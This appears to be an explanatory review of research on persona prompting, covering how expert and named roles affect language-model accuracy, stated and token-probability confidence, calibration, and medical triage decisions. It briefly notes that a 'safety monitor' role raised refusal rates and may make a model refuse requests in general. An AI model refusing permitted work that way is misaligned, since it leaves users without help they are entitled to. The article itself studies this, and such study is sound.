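# Does asking an AI model to play a named expert change what it knows, or only how confident it sounds?

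## What a persona prompt could change

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. Users steer the model through the prompt, the text that precedes the answer. A persona prompt is an instruction, usually at the start of the prompt, to answer as a certain kind of person or a specific individual. A typical one is "You are an expert in mathematics."

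People use persona prompts mainly to get better work out of a model. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) identifies three aims for expert personas from the research literature. They should improve the model's performance, their irrelevant details should not affect it, and their relevant details should. These aims don't include how certain the answer sounds. But readers who can't check an answer have little else to judge it by, and an instruction to speak as an expert may well also be an instruction to sound confident. This is why it matters whether a role changes what a model knows or only how confident it sounds.

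### Three forms of the request

A generic expert role ("You are a physicist") gives a profession or field but no name. A named persona ("You are Lord Kelvin") specifies a real person, living or dead. A third-person question ("What would Lord Kelvin say about the age of the Earth?") leaves the model in its own voice and asks it to report on someone.

The difference matters most in judging whether an answer is good. A generic physicist has no record to check against, so the only test is whether the physics is right. Kelvin left a record, in which he estimated the Earth's age at tens of millions of years. The accepted figure is about 4.5 billion, so a model asked for the Earth's age can't both play Kelvin faithfully and answer correctly. Asking in the third person what Kelvin would have said avoids the conflict, because "tens of millions of years" is then the correct answer.

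Wording also affects results directly. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected prompts from 47 papers and found three common formats: direct address ("You are..."), third person ("Think of...") and a mock interview that the model continues. They tested all three on five open models. The interview format produced less stereotyped self-descriptions and survey answers closer to those of the real groups. So did signaling a group through a surname instead of a label. The personas were demographic groups, such as Hispanic women, and the surnames didn't refer to specific people, so the study covers neither job titles nor named experts. Still, its results are a reason to test whether findings from one form of persona prompt hold for another, since most experiments on expertise use generic roles rather than named experts.

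### Why a role might help

A model learns by predicting how existing text continues, and that text includes both physics papers and guesses about physics on internet forums. The usual argument is that a prompt that looks like the start of an expert's page should make the model more likely to continue as an expert would.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, made an early version of this case for GPT-3. They proposed that a famous figure can serve as a "memetic proxy", a shorthand for instructions that would otherwise take paragraphs. For example, a prompt could put a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand to get a certain kind of answer. Their experiment, however, tested a job title rather than a named person. They had two sizes of GPT-3 translate French. With a standard prompt without examples, the smaller model scored 15.9 on BLEU, a measure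 of overlap with a reference translation, and the larger scored 18.7. When the prompt said that a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase", the scores rose to 26.5 and 32.9. A third prompt, which held only the names of the two languages and a colon, scored 23.5 and 33.3, so the translator sentence did no better than this simpler prompt on the larger model. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that a prompt mostly locates a task the model has already learned.

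Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, extended the idea from skill to truthfulness. They hypothesize that truthful writers share features of style and content, that untruthful writers share others, and that a model infers which kind of writer produced the text it is continuing. In support, they showed that a classifier could use a model's internal state to predict whether an answer would be truthful before the model produced it, and that training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful on unrelated topics. If the hypothesis is right, an expert role could make a model answer more truthfully. But it might not, because many people online claim expertise and then get things wrong, and a model trained on their text has learned that pattern too.

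### What a prompt cannot add

A model's factual knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers set in training, which don't change during a conversation. The prompt "You are a cardiologist" contains no facts about cardiology, so unlike a prompt that includes a textbook chapter, it can't supply a fact the model didn't learn in training.

Stored facts are different, because models often fail to produce them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model hadn't stored from facts it had stored but couldn't recall. They tested storage by giving the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and having it complete the statement or answer a question about it. They tested recall by asking for the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and from both directions (where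 did this band first play, and which band first played here). Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without intermediate reasoning, failed to recall 26–34% of them.

A persona prompt could help a model retrieve facts that it has stored but cannot recall directly. Reasoning before answering already does this. In models built for such reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of these facts, compared with 5–20% of facts that were not stored.

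It is less clear whether a persona prompt can also help a model recall a fact. Calderon and colleagues tested no personas, and their results offer some support for either answer. A model may produce a fact when given the paragraph that originally preceded it but not when asked a bare question, so surrounding text clearly matters. But rewording the question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons. A line such as "You are a historian" adds more context than rewording does, but far less than the original paragraph.

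The only direct test of named personas is small and measures knowledge of the person's own statements. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) gave an AI agent 20 questions about obscure remarks by four well-known AI researchers (Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean). Under the main grader, the agent answered 8 correctly with no persona and 5 with a one-line persona that named the researcher. It answered all 20 with a file compiled from the researcher's public work, as expected, because the questions came from the same material. A plain keyword search over that material was enough to answer 15 to 17. The difference between 8 and 5 is too small to show that naming the researcher reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped.

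The one-line persona did change how the agent failed. Without a persona, the agent declined when it did not know the researcher's position, and it never attributed a wrong one on these 20 questions. It gave a wrong position on 1 to 3 of them when it had the persona, depending on the grader. Asked what Kaiming He calls the most important discovery of deep learning, the persona named residual connections, the technique he is best known for. The documented answer is that what a network learns on one task transfers to others. So few errors are thin evidence, as Kassis acknowledges, although all four graders saw the same pattern. The pattern is what one would expect if a persona left the agent's knowledge unchanged but made it more willing to answer.

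### Knowledge, answer, confidence and tone

A persona prompt doesn't change the model's stored knowledge, for the reason just given. It could change at least four other things: the answer the model chooses, the confidence it states, the probability it assigns to its own answer, and its tone. These need not change together.

A persona can change a model's answer, for better or worse, without changing what the model knows. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) asked a small model, Mistral-7B, for the probability that two dice total at least 3. With no role, it correctly reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes falls short, which gives 35/36. Given the generic role of a math expert, it counted nine such outcomes. Hu and colleagues tentatively suggest that a persona pushes the model to follow instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

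Tone covers vocabulary, structure, level of detail and voice. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, a 2026 comparison of persona prompts across 1,140 open questions and 38 expert roles, found that generic roles gave answers more depth of expertise but made them less clear. Named personas can also produce a recognizable voice, though this doesn't show that the advice is better. In the tests by Kassis, AI judges that read short pieces of advice written with the one-line persona picked the right researcher out of four names 67–83% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

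A model's confidence can mean two things. Stated confidence is the probability or degree of certainty that the model writes in its answer, such as "I am 90% sure". Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to the answer it chose, which researchers can see only with access to the model's internals or to an interface that reports it. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 30 open models and found an average correlation across individual questions of only 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also found that criticism, approval and irrelevant text, when placed before the task, each raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the token probabilities. None of these additions was a persona, but they show that text with no information about the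 question can make a model sound more confident.

Why a model's stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities is an open research question. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two main possibilities. Stated confidence may be a readout of the token probabilities, or it may be a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. If it is a readout, a persona that raises one should raise the other, whereas if it is a separate evaluation, a persona could raise stated confidence alone.

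Token-probability confidence also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given and changed only the text in front of them. Average token-probability confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a best guess and a probability. A persona prompt adds text too, so if it shifts token-probability confidence, the cause may be the extra words rather than the expertise.

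### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model states 70% on a hundred answers, about 70 of them should be correct. The common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence, often ten, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

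ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in that group. The sum runs over all groups, and a score of zero is perfect. The score depends somewhat on where the borders between groups fall, a weakness that *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) notes in its own use of the measure.

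Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still give no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a set of answers, half of them right, and an estimator that assigned 50% confidence to every one. Its ECE was zero, but right and wrong answers got the same score. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation. The simulated estimator scored 0.5, which means no separation.

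### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 100 questions without a persona prompt (the no-role condition). It gets 60 right and states 70% confidence each time. All the answers fall into one group, so the ECE is the gap between 60% and 70%, or 10 percentage points. If the model is then told to play an expert and given the same questions, two things might happen.

| Condition | Right out of 100 | Stated confidence | Calibration gap |
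|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 60 | 70% | 10 points |
| Role, accuracy unchanged | 60 | 90% | 30 points |
| Role, accuracy higher | 80 | 90% | 10 points |

If accuracy stays at 60, the gap between confidence and accuracy triples, and the role has changed only how confident the model sounds. This is confidence inflation, a rise in expressed confidence that exceeds any rise in accuracy. If accuracy climbs to 80, the extra 20 points of confidence match 20 more correct answers, so the model is as overconfident as before. It still hasn't learned anything, because its parameters are the same, but it has made better use of what it had stored. In an intermediate case, with 65 correct answers and 90% confidence, the gain in accuracy matches only 5 of the 20 extra points of confidence.

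An expert role could also make the model's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and an average can hide this loss. Suppose that without a role the model states 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right, and states 50% on another 50 and gets 15 right. It still has 60 right answers, an average confidence of 70% and an ECE of 10 points. But its confidence now helps separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.81, and a careful user would double-check the answers marked 50%. If the expert role then leads the model to state 90% on everything, AUROC falls to 0.5. The same 60 answers are right, but the user can no longer tell from the stated confidence which ones to check.

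## Benchmark tests: do expert roles produce more correct answers?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. To test an expert role, researchers give a model the same questions with and without the role and compare its accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. Many of these tests use MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

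Since 2023, benchmark tests of expert roles have found accuracy gains of more than 70 percentage points, losses of more than 20, and many differences too small to tell from chance. On factual questions, a short expert role usually makes little difference. The largest gains and losses seem to come from changes in how a model works through a problem or sets out its answer. This evidence all concerns general descriptions, such as job titles and fields of expertise. None of the studies below measured accuracy when a model was given the name of a real expert.

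### Early results, 2023–2024

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on MMLU questions by asking which answer it would choose if it were a certain expert. For a high school computer science question, the role could be an expert in that subject, in another technical subject, or in an unrelated one such as history. The model scored highest as an expert in the exact subject, lower as an expert in a related subject, and lowest as an expert in an unrelated one. This order held in all four of MMLU's broad areas.

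The comparison had no condition without a role. The closest substitute was an average over four neutral roles, such as "student" and "person", and with ChatGPT these did about as well as the experts in related subjects. Without a no-role score, a gap between experts and non-experts might only mean that the wrong role lowers accuracy. Another experiment by Salewski and colleagues shows how much a role can lower accuracy. ChatGPT described car models in the voices of people of different ages, and an image-recognition model used the descriptions to identify photographs. It identified about 4% of the cars from descriptions in a two-year-old's voice and 54.9% from those in a 20-year-old's. ChatGPT had the same stored facts about cars in both cases, but the younger role kept it from using them.

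*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 write a detailed description of the ideal expert for each request and then answer as that expert. GPT-4 compared the answers to 500 requests, preferring the expert's answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer 23% of the time. This comparison didn't measure accuracy, and the expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, so GPT-4 may have preferred them partly for their detail. Roles similarly added depth to long answers in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the same technique on reasoning benchmarks with right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

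In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared the accuracy of a 2023 version of ChatGPT with and without a role on 12 sets of reasoning problems. The role raised accuracy on 10 sets and made almost no difference on the other two, where the model already scored above 97%. On AQuA, a set of 254 algebra problems with five options each, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. On Last Letter, where the model has to join the last letters of several words, it rose from 23.8% to 84.2%.

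These prompts did much more than name a job. The AQuA prompt described an excellent math teacher who always teaches problems correctly, and it continued with an enthusiastic reply in which the model accepted the role. Kong and colleagues sampled several such replies and kept the best one. A single line that made the model a math teacher reached only 57.1%, which is nine more correct answers than with no role. They also tried roles with no connection to mathematics, using the longer format:

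| Role | Accuracy on AQuA |
|---|---|
| Math teacher | 63.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% |
| Police officer | 59.8% |
| Farmer | 59.8% |
| Doctor | 56.3% |
| Writer | 55.5% |
| No role | 53.5% |
| Careless student | 51.6% |
| Math rookie | 45.3% |

Expertise can't explain why the farmer role beat no role by six points. Kong and colleagues propose that role-play leads the model to write out its reasoning, much as the instruction "Let's think step by step" does. This fits the Last Letter result well, because ChatGPT with no role tended to answer outright and get it wrong. It also skipped the steps on two other tasks, where the step-by-step instruction did better than the role, with 98.8% against 89.4% on tracking coin flips and 73.5% against 67.7% on tracking swapped objects. The explanation is less complete for AQuA, where the model already wrote out its steps without a role and the instruction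 added almost nothing.

On factual questions, however, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) found no role that was significantly better than using none. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, they tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions, using nine open models from four families. Most of the roles were occupations, and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. Most roles made no detectable difference to accuracy, and some lowered it. Roles that matched the field of the question did better than those that didn't, but only by about 0.4 percentage points.

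In *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) tested three models on the 12 sets of problems that Kong and colleagues had used. The models answered each question with and without a role that a model had chosen to suit it. For Llama 3 8B, the role lowered accuracy on seven of the 12 sets, usually by less than three percentage points. For GPT-4, the role raised accuracy on AQuA from 68.2% to 74.8% and on Last Letter from 19.8% to 92.8%. Llama 3 scored about 86% on Last Letter either way, which suggests that it already worked through the letters one at a time without the role.

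A small change in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. In one comparison on AQuA, Kim and colleagues found that the model got 40 questions (15.75%) right only with a role and 35 (13.78%) right only without one. The net gain of five could easily be chance, but the results differed on almost a third of the questions. Some of those would probably have changed anyway if the model had answered twice with the same prompt. Kim and colleagues also describe one way a role can lead to a wrong answer. A math problem set on a construction site led the model to choose "civil engineer" as the role, and it then got the mathematics wrong.

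### Three tests of an expert role

By 2025 researchers had published many individual results but had not agreed on what a role should do. Luz de Araujo and colleagues turned their three aims for expert personas into measurements and applied them to nine open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions in total and covered factual knowledge, logic and mathematics.

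*Expertise advantage* is the accuracy with an expert role minus the accuracy with no role. It should be zero or higher, since an expert role should do no harm. *Robustness* is the lowest accuracy among a group of roles with details irrelevant to the task, such as a first name or a favorite color, minus the no-role accuracy. It should be zero. *Fidelity* is how closely the ranking of roles by accuracy matches the expected ranking, in which roles with more relevant expertise or education score higher. It is measured with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 when the two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

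With expert roles, accuracy rose or showed no significant change on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. Clear gains were less common. The best case was Llama 3.1 70B, which improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none when its role was an expert in a fairly specific field, such as ancient history. Even narrower roles, such as an expert in Minoan civilization, lowered Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as they improved.

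Across all models and tasks, the specific and narrow experts produced small but significant gains, while broad ones such as "an expert in math" did not. These gains may come from hints in the roles rather than greater knowledge. Another model, Gemma 2 27B, wrote the specific and narrow roles after reading each question, so a role such as "an expert in properties of the ceiling function" reveals what the question is about.

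The models did worst on robustness. Telling a model its name or favorite color changed accuracy significantly on 14% to 59% of the tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. Taking the worst of 12 names exaggerates the harm, because one is likely to score low by chance. But a separate analysis of all the names and colors also found a significant drop. Larger models were no more robust. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details helped only those with at least 70 billion parameters.

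Fidelity was strongest for education. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, roles with more schooling scored higher on 51% to 88% of the tasks. The expert's field mattered less. On most tasks, experts from the right field, a neighboring field and an unrelated field scored about the same. Each step closer to the right field added 0.2 points on average, close to the small effect Zheng and colleagues found.

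### When roles lower accuracy

Hu and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion with small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the method from *ExpertPrompting* to create roles of three lengths. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest.

Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open questions in eight categories, with an AI judge that marks each answer out of 10. The long expert roles raised marks in five categories: extraction (finding information in a text) by 0.65, STEM by 0.60, reasoning by 0.40, and writing and roleplay by smaller amounts. Marks fell by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in humanities and 0.10 in math. They conclude that roles help where style, format and tone matter and hurt where the model has to retrieve knowledge or follow strict logic.

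With only ten questions each, the category results are too unstable to rely on so heavily. In the fuller results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the gain in extraction shrinks to 0.20 and the loss in humanities grows to 0.85, while the overall average is almost the same with a role (7.53) as without one (7.56). Mistral-7B scored lower with a role in all eight categories, and its average fell from 8.74 to 7.16. If roles reliably helped with style, Mistral should have gained at least in writing and roleplay.

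The drop on MMLU is more consistent, since it appears in all five models with full results. Its size varies enormously:

| Model | No role | Matching expert | Average of 12 roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The last two rows show reasoning-distilled models, which learned to write long chains of reasoning by imitating a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. On MT-Bench, both gained in reasoning, coding and STEM with almost any role. R1-Llama-8B's reasoning score rose from 5.35 to 6.35 with the matching expert, and to an average of 6.24 across all 12 roles, which included a critic and a safety monitor. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to the added text, which seems to trigger the long reasoning that these models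 learned from DeepSeek-R1. Similarly, the farmer and police officer roles helped on AQuA without any relevant expertise.

### Do roles interfere with recall?

Hu and colleagues tentatively suggest that roles lower MMLU scores because they favor instruction-following over recall. They did not test this directly, but some of their results fit it. Longer roles, which contain more instructions, caused larger losses. Llama 3.1 8B, which they rank as the model most strongly trained to obey such instructions, lost 22 points, while Mistral-7B, at the other end of their ranking, lost 1.4. Roles can also strengthen other behavior that models learn from instruction training. A "safety monitor" role raised the rate at which a model refused harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%.

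Other results fit less well. In social sciences, Llama's accuracy was 21.8% with the matching expert role and 77.3% without a role. Guessing would give about 25%, so a model that had only lost access to its facts should not score lower than that. The low score suggests a different fault, such as answers in a format the scoring method misread or a tendency to choose the same letter. Some of Llama's loss may not be due to the role, because removing the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) without adding a role lowered its score by 4.4 points.

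The dice problem described earlier doesn't show a failure of recall either, because the error was in counting. The model, playing a math expert, counted nine outcomes instead of one, and the judge's mark fell from 9 to 1.5 out of 10.

If roles impaired recall in general, other studies should also show the damage, but they mostly don't. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was insensitive to all 162 of their roles on MMLU questions, although Hu and colleagues recorded a clear drop for the same model on the same benchmark. Even the shortest roles Hu and colleagues used may have differed enough from "You are a lawyer" to explain the different results, but then the cause would be something about the prompt and not roles as such. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert roles helped or did no harm in history, which depends heavily on recall, but hurt or failed to help in physics and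 engineering, where many questions require calculation. A recall problem would more likely produce the opposite pattern.

A long role might simply be a distraction, so it would help to know how neutral text of the same length affects accuracy. A direct test could take facts that a model has been shown to store, as Calderon and colleagues did, and compare how many it recalls with a role, with neutral text and with neither. For now, Hu and colleagues' explanation is a reasonable guess about some small models. Their evidence that long roles can lower MMLU scores is much stronger than their evidence about the cause.

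### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task and model. The largest gains, on Last Letter, occurred when a model would otherwise have skipped the steps needed to solve the problem. A role that prompts the model to write out those steps can then help a great deal, but so can a direct instruction. A model that reasons step by step by default has less to gain, so the large gains of 2023 are a poor guide to what a role does now. The tests above mostly used older or smaller models, and the only ones built for long reasoning were the two small distilled models.

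In tasks that call for decisions, a role may change how a model describes itself without changing what it does. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, had models set strategies for a board game of world conquest while playing one of 50 characters, such as a retired intelligence officer or a struggling student. When a model set its strategy directly from the description, characters that suggested strategic skill mostly did no better than the others. Those characters did do better when the model first answered a personality questionnaire in character and the researchers converted its answers into a strategy. In other settings, the role description alone can change a model's judgment, such as how urgently it thinks a patient needs care.

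The prompts also differ greatly, from three words to a full paragraph or a staged conversation that describes the task. On AQuA, the longest version of the math teacher prompt scored 6.7 points higher than the shortest, while on MMLU the longest expert prompts did worst. Wording alone can change results, so *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases in all seven models and all five datasets. A role's content therefore affects results, but this doesn't mean that expert roles improve accuracy.

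Scoring can create a large apparent effect when the model's ability hasn't changed. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, combining expert roles with an instruction to think step by step. Their largest gain was 44 points, when Gemma 3 12B went from 23% to 67% on the algebra benchmark AQuA. The scoring program, which searched each response for an option letter, probably misread many of the original answers. The starting score was close to the 20% expected from guessing, but the same model solved about 85% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K without a role. The same scoring problem probably explains why Gemma 2 9B, in the role of a poet, scored only 3.9% on AQuA, far below the score expected from guessing.

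Researchers can also make roles look better by picking the best one after seeing the scores. For each model and benchmark, Khan and colleagues report only the best combination of role and position in the prompt. They tested each of the 15 open models with two roles in three positions, so the best of six role prompts was compared with two baselines, one with the step-by-step instruction and one without. If the differences between prompts had no effect and scores varied only by chance, each of the eight scores would be equally likely to be the highest, and the best role prompt would beat both baselines 75% of the time. Khan and colleagues found an advantage in about two-thirds of cases, which is no more than chance could produce. They did not run paired significance tests, and they caution against giving much weight to single-digit gains on small datasets.

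Picking the best role separately for each question exaggerates the benefit even more. When Zheng and colleagues did this, accuracy rose well above the no-role score. But with 162 attempts at a four-option question, even random guessing would almost always produce a right answer, and nobody can tell which attempt is right without already knowing the answer. The researchers then tried methods a real user could apply, such as choosing the role that had done best on other questions or training a classifier to predict a good one. Most of these methods were only slightly better than choosing a role at random, and for the Qwen model they were worse.

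The effects are mostly small once we exclude results that depend on skipped steps, doubtful scoring or selection after the fact. The strongest evidence for a benefit comes from Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who found gains from specific expert roles, but even those gains may come from the role's hint about the topic. The strongest evidence for harm comes from long role descriptions in small models. A user who adds "You are an expert in biology" to a biology question should expect about the same accuracy, with some answers changing from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

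### The missing tests with named experts

A role such as "You are Marie Curie" might work differently from "You are a physicist". The name points to a particular body of writing and a high standard of work, which could help, but it could also bring in the person's errors, such as Kelvin's underestimate of the Earth's age. The studies above can't show which effect is larger, because none of them asked a model to play a real expert.

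Some of them did use names, but not the names of real experts. The 12 in the robustness test by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, such as Alexander and Yumi, were first names that referred to nobody in particular and implied no expertise. The test shows that an irrelevant name can lower accuracy, but it is weak evidence of what a well-known scientist's name would do. The same researchers reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance. The kinds of persona they describe include occupations, fields of expertise, invented first names, a devil's advocate and a coin, but no real experts.

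Kassis's small test named real researchers, but its questions were about their own remarks, not the science. It therefore doesn't show whether a model answers more physics questions correctly when playing a famous physicist than when playing an unnamed one or no role at all.

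## Triage and forecasting: when a role changes the decision

Most benchmark questions ask for a fact or the solution to a problem, but other tasks call for judgment under uncertainty, such as how urgently a patient needs care or how likely an event is. A role can make a model more likely to give a particular answer, which can raise or lower its score even when the model is no better at telling one case from another. Almost all the evidence here concerns job titles or unnamed professional biographies. The main exception used a fictional script with two real forecasters as characters.

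### Emergency roles in medical triage

Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, tested five language models built for medicine: four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and MedGemma-27B. The models chose whether each patient should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. An emergency department had seen 1,466 of the patients for a suspected stroke or transient ischemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain. Another 201 cases, which the researchers call primary care, described symptoms of mostly less urgent problems.

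The prompts differed in only one sentence, which assigned the model one of three generic roles (emergency department physician, emergency department nurse or helpful assistant). The no-role condition omitted that sentence.

On the emergency cases, the physician and nurse roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points and lowered ECE by about as much. On the primary care cases, the same roles often cut accuracy by about 10 points and made calibration worse. Abdullahi and colleagues report only a modest net gain over all cases. The emergency set was seven times larger, so a gain of 20 points there and a loss of 10 on the primary care set would average out to a gain of about 16. This suggests that gains of 20 points were not typical, unless the researchers gave the two sets equal weight.

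### A lower threshold or better knowledge

A shift in the model's decision threshold, meaning how urgent a case has to look before the model answers "emergency", could explain the reversal. If a role lowers the threshold, the model catches more real emergencies but also raises more false alarms. The extra catches outnumber the extra false alarms when most cases in the set are emergencies, and the reverse is true when few are.

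An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model rates each case as high, medium or low urgency. Among patients who need emergency care, it rates 60% high, 30% medium and 10% low. Among patients who don't, it rates 10% high, 30% medium and 60% low. With no role, it answers "emergency" only when the rating is high. When asked to play an emergency physician, it gives the same ratings but also answers "emergency" when the rating is medium.

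| Set of 100 cases | Condition | "Emergency" answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency set (90 need emergency care) | No role | 55 | 63 |
| Emergency set (90 need emergency care) | Emergency role | 85 | 87 |
| Routine set (30 need emergency care) | No role | 25 | 81 |
| Routine set (30 need emergency care) | Emergency role | 55 | 69 |

With the role, the model gets 24 more answers right in the first set and 12 fewer in the second, although it judges every patient exactly as before. If the role had improved the model's medical judgment, it would have rated more of the real emergencies high and more of the other cases low, and accuracy could have risen in both sets. AUROC can detect such an improvement because it measures how well the urgency ratings separate emergencies from other cases. It is 0.825 both with and without the role.

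The example also shows how ECE can improve just because accuracy did. Suppose the model has 90% confidence in every answer. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 27 points to 3 in the emergency set and grows from 9 to 21 in the routine set. In the real study, accuracy and ECE on emergency cases also moved by about the same amount, as they would if the role had left confidence unchanged. The researchers calculated confidence from the token probabilities of the three answer letters, so their results don't show whether an emergency role makes a model sound more certain.

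Two other measures in the study partly test the threshold explanation. The first, risk propensity, is the share of all cases that a model labels as high urgency, whether or not the label is correct. Medical roles raised it by as much as 0.21, in HuatuoGPT-7B. If nearly all the patients in the emergency set needed emergency care, an extra 21 "emergency" answers per 100 cases could explain a gain of about 20 points without any improvement in judgment.

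Risk sensitivity is the number of false alarms divided by the number of missed emergencies. Medical roles also raised this ratio, by up to 0.76 in HuatuoGPT-70B, shifting the balance of errors toward false alarms. With the plain physician role, HuatuoGPT-72B had a ratio of only 0.01, or about one false alarm for every hundred missed emergencies. A model whose errors are almost all missed emergencies can gain accuracy simply by answering "emergency" more often.

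These figures are consistent with a lower threshold but don't establish one. The largest changes come from different models, and Abdullahi and colleagues don't give the mix of correct labels in each set. An emergency role might also help a model use what it has stored about strokes, which would be a real improvement on those cases. Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that personas act as "behavioral priors" that suit some settings and not others, which is consistent with both explanations.

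One way to separate them would be to compare AUROC with and without the role, using the probability each model gives to "emergency". Another would be to replace the role with a plain instruction to choose emergency care when in doubt. If that produced the same gains and losses, the role's expertise would explain little of either. It would also help to test the role of primary care physician, which the study didn't include, on the routine cases.

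A lower threshold can be reasonable. Patients who see an emergency physician are sicker on average than people who ask an assistant a question, so the role gives the model information about who the patient is likely to be. That information is useful if the role matches the real setting but misleading otherwise. The same caution applies to the "safety monitor" role that Hu and colleagues tested, since a model that refuses more harmful requests may just be more likely to refuse requests in general.

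### Preferred answers and written answers

A role might change which label a model gives the highest probability, or only which label it writes. To distinguish the two, Abdullahi and colleagues calculated a consistency rate, the percentage of readable answers in which the written letter is also the most probable of the three letters. If a model gives "routine care" the highest probability but writes "emergency", the case counts as a mismatch.

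On emergency cases, medical roles raised consistency by about 4 points in HuatuoGPT-72B and had mixed or negligible effects in other models. On primary care cases, they lowered consistency by about 20 points in some of the smaller models. In those models, the role seems to have changed the written answer more than the underlying preference, or moved the two in different directions. The threshold explanation fits either result, because a model can write "emergency" more often whether or not its probabilities change to match.

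### Bold and cautious physicians

The researchers also described the emergency physician as "bold" or "cautious". The cautious physician sent more people to emergency care than the bold one in HuatuoGPT-72B (risk propensity of 0.72 against 0.69), but fewer in MedGemma-27B (0.85 against 0.87). In three of the five models, both styles raised risk propensity slightly above that of the plain physician. The wording may be part of the problem, because a "bold" physician could be one who sends patients home or one who escalates quickly. Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that style is not a reliable way to control how much risk a model takes.

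Three clinicians, all co-authors, then compared pairs of responses without knowing which role had produced each one. Some pairs answered patients' questions designed to draw out unsafe advice, and others explained triage decisions. When the clinicians were at least 50% confident in their choice, they preferred the medical role's response 77.5% of the time for the patients' questions and 59.2% of the time for the triage explanations.

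The clinicians were much less sure about the triage explanations. The study reports low confidence for 95.9% of responses on reasoning quality. That percentage probably counts pairs on which at least one clinician was unsure, since otherwise only about six responses would remain, and six couldn't produce the 59.2% figure. Either way, doctors who read the explanations side by side were seldom confident which was better reasoned. A patient who sees only one explanation is less able to tell sound judgment from a greater readiness to say "emergency".

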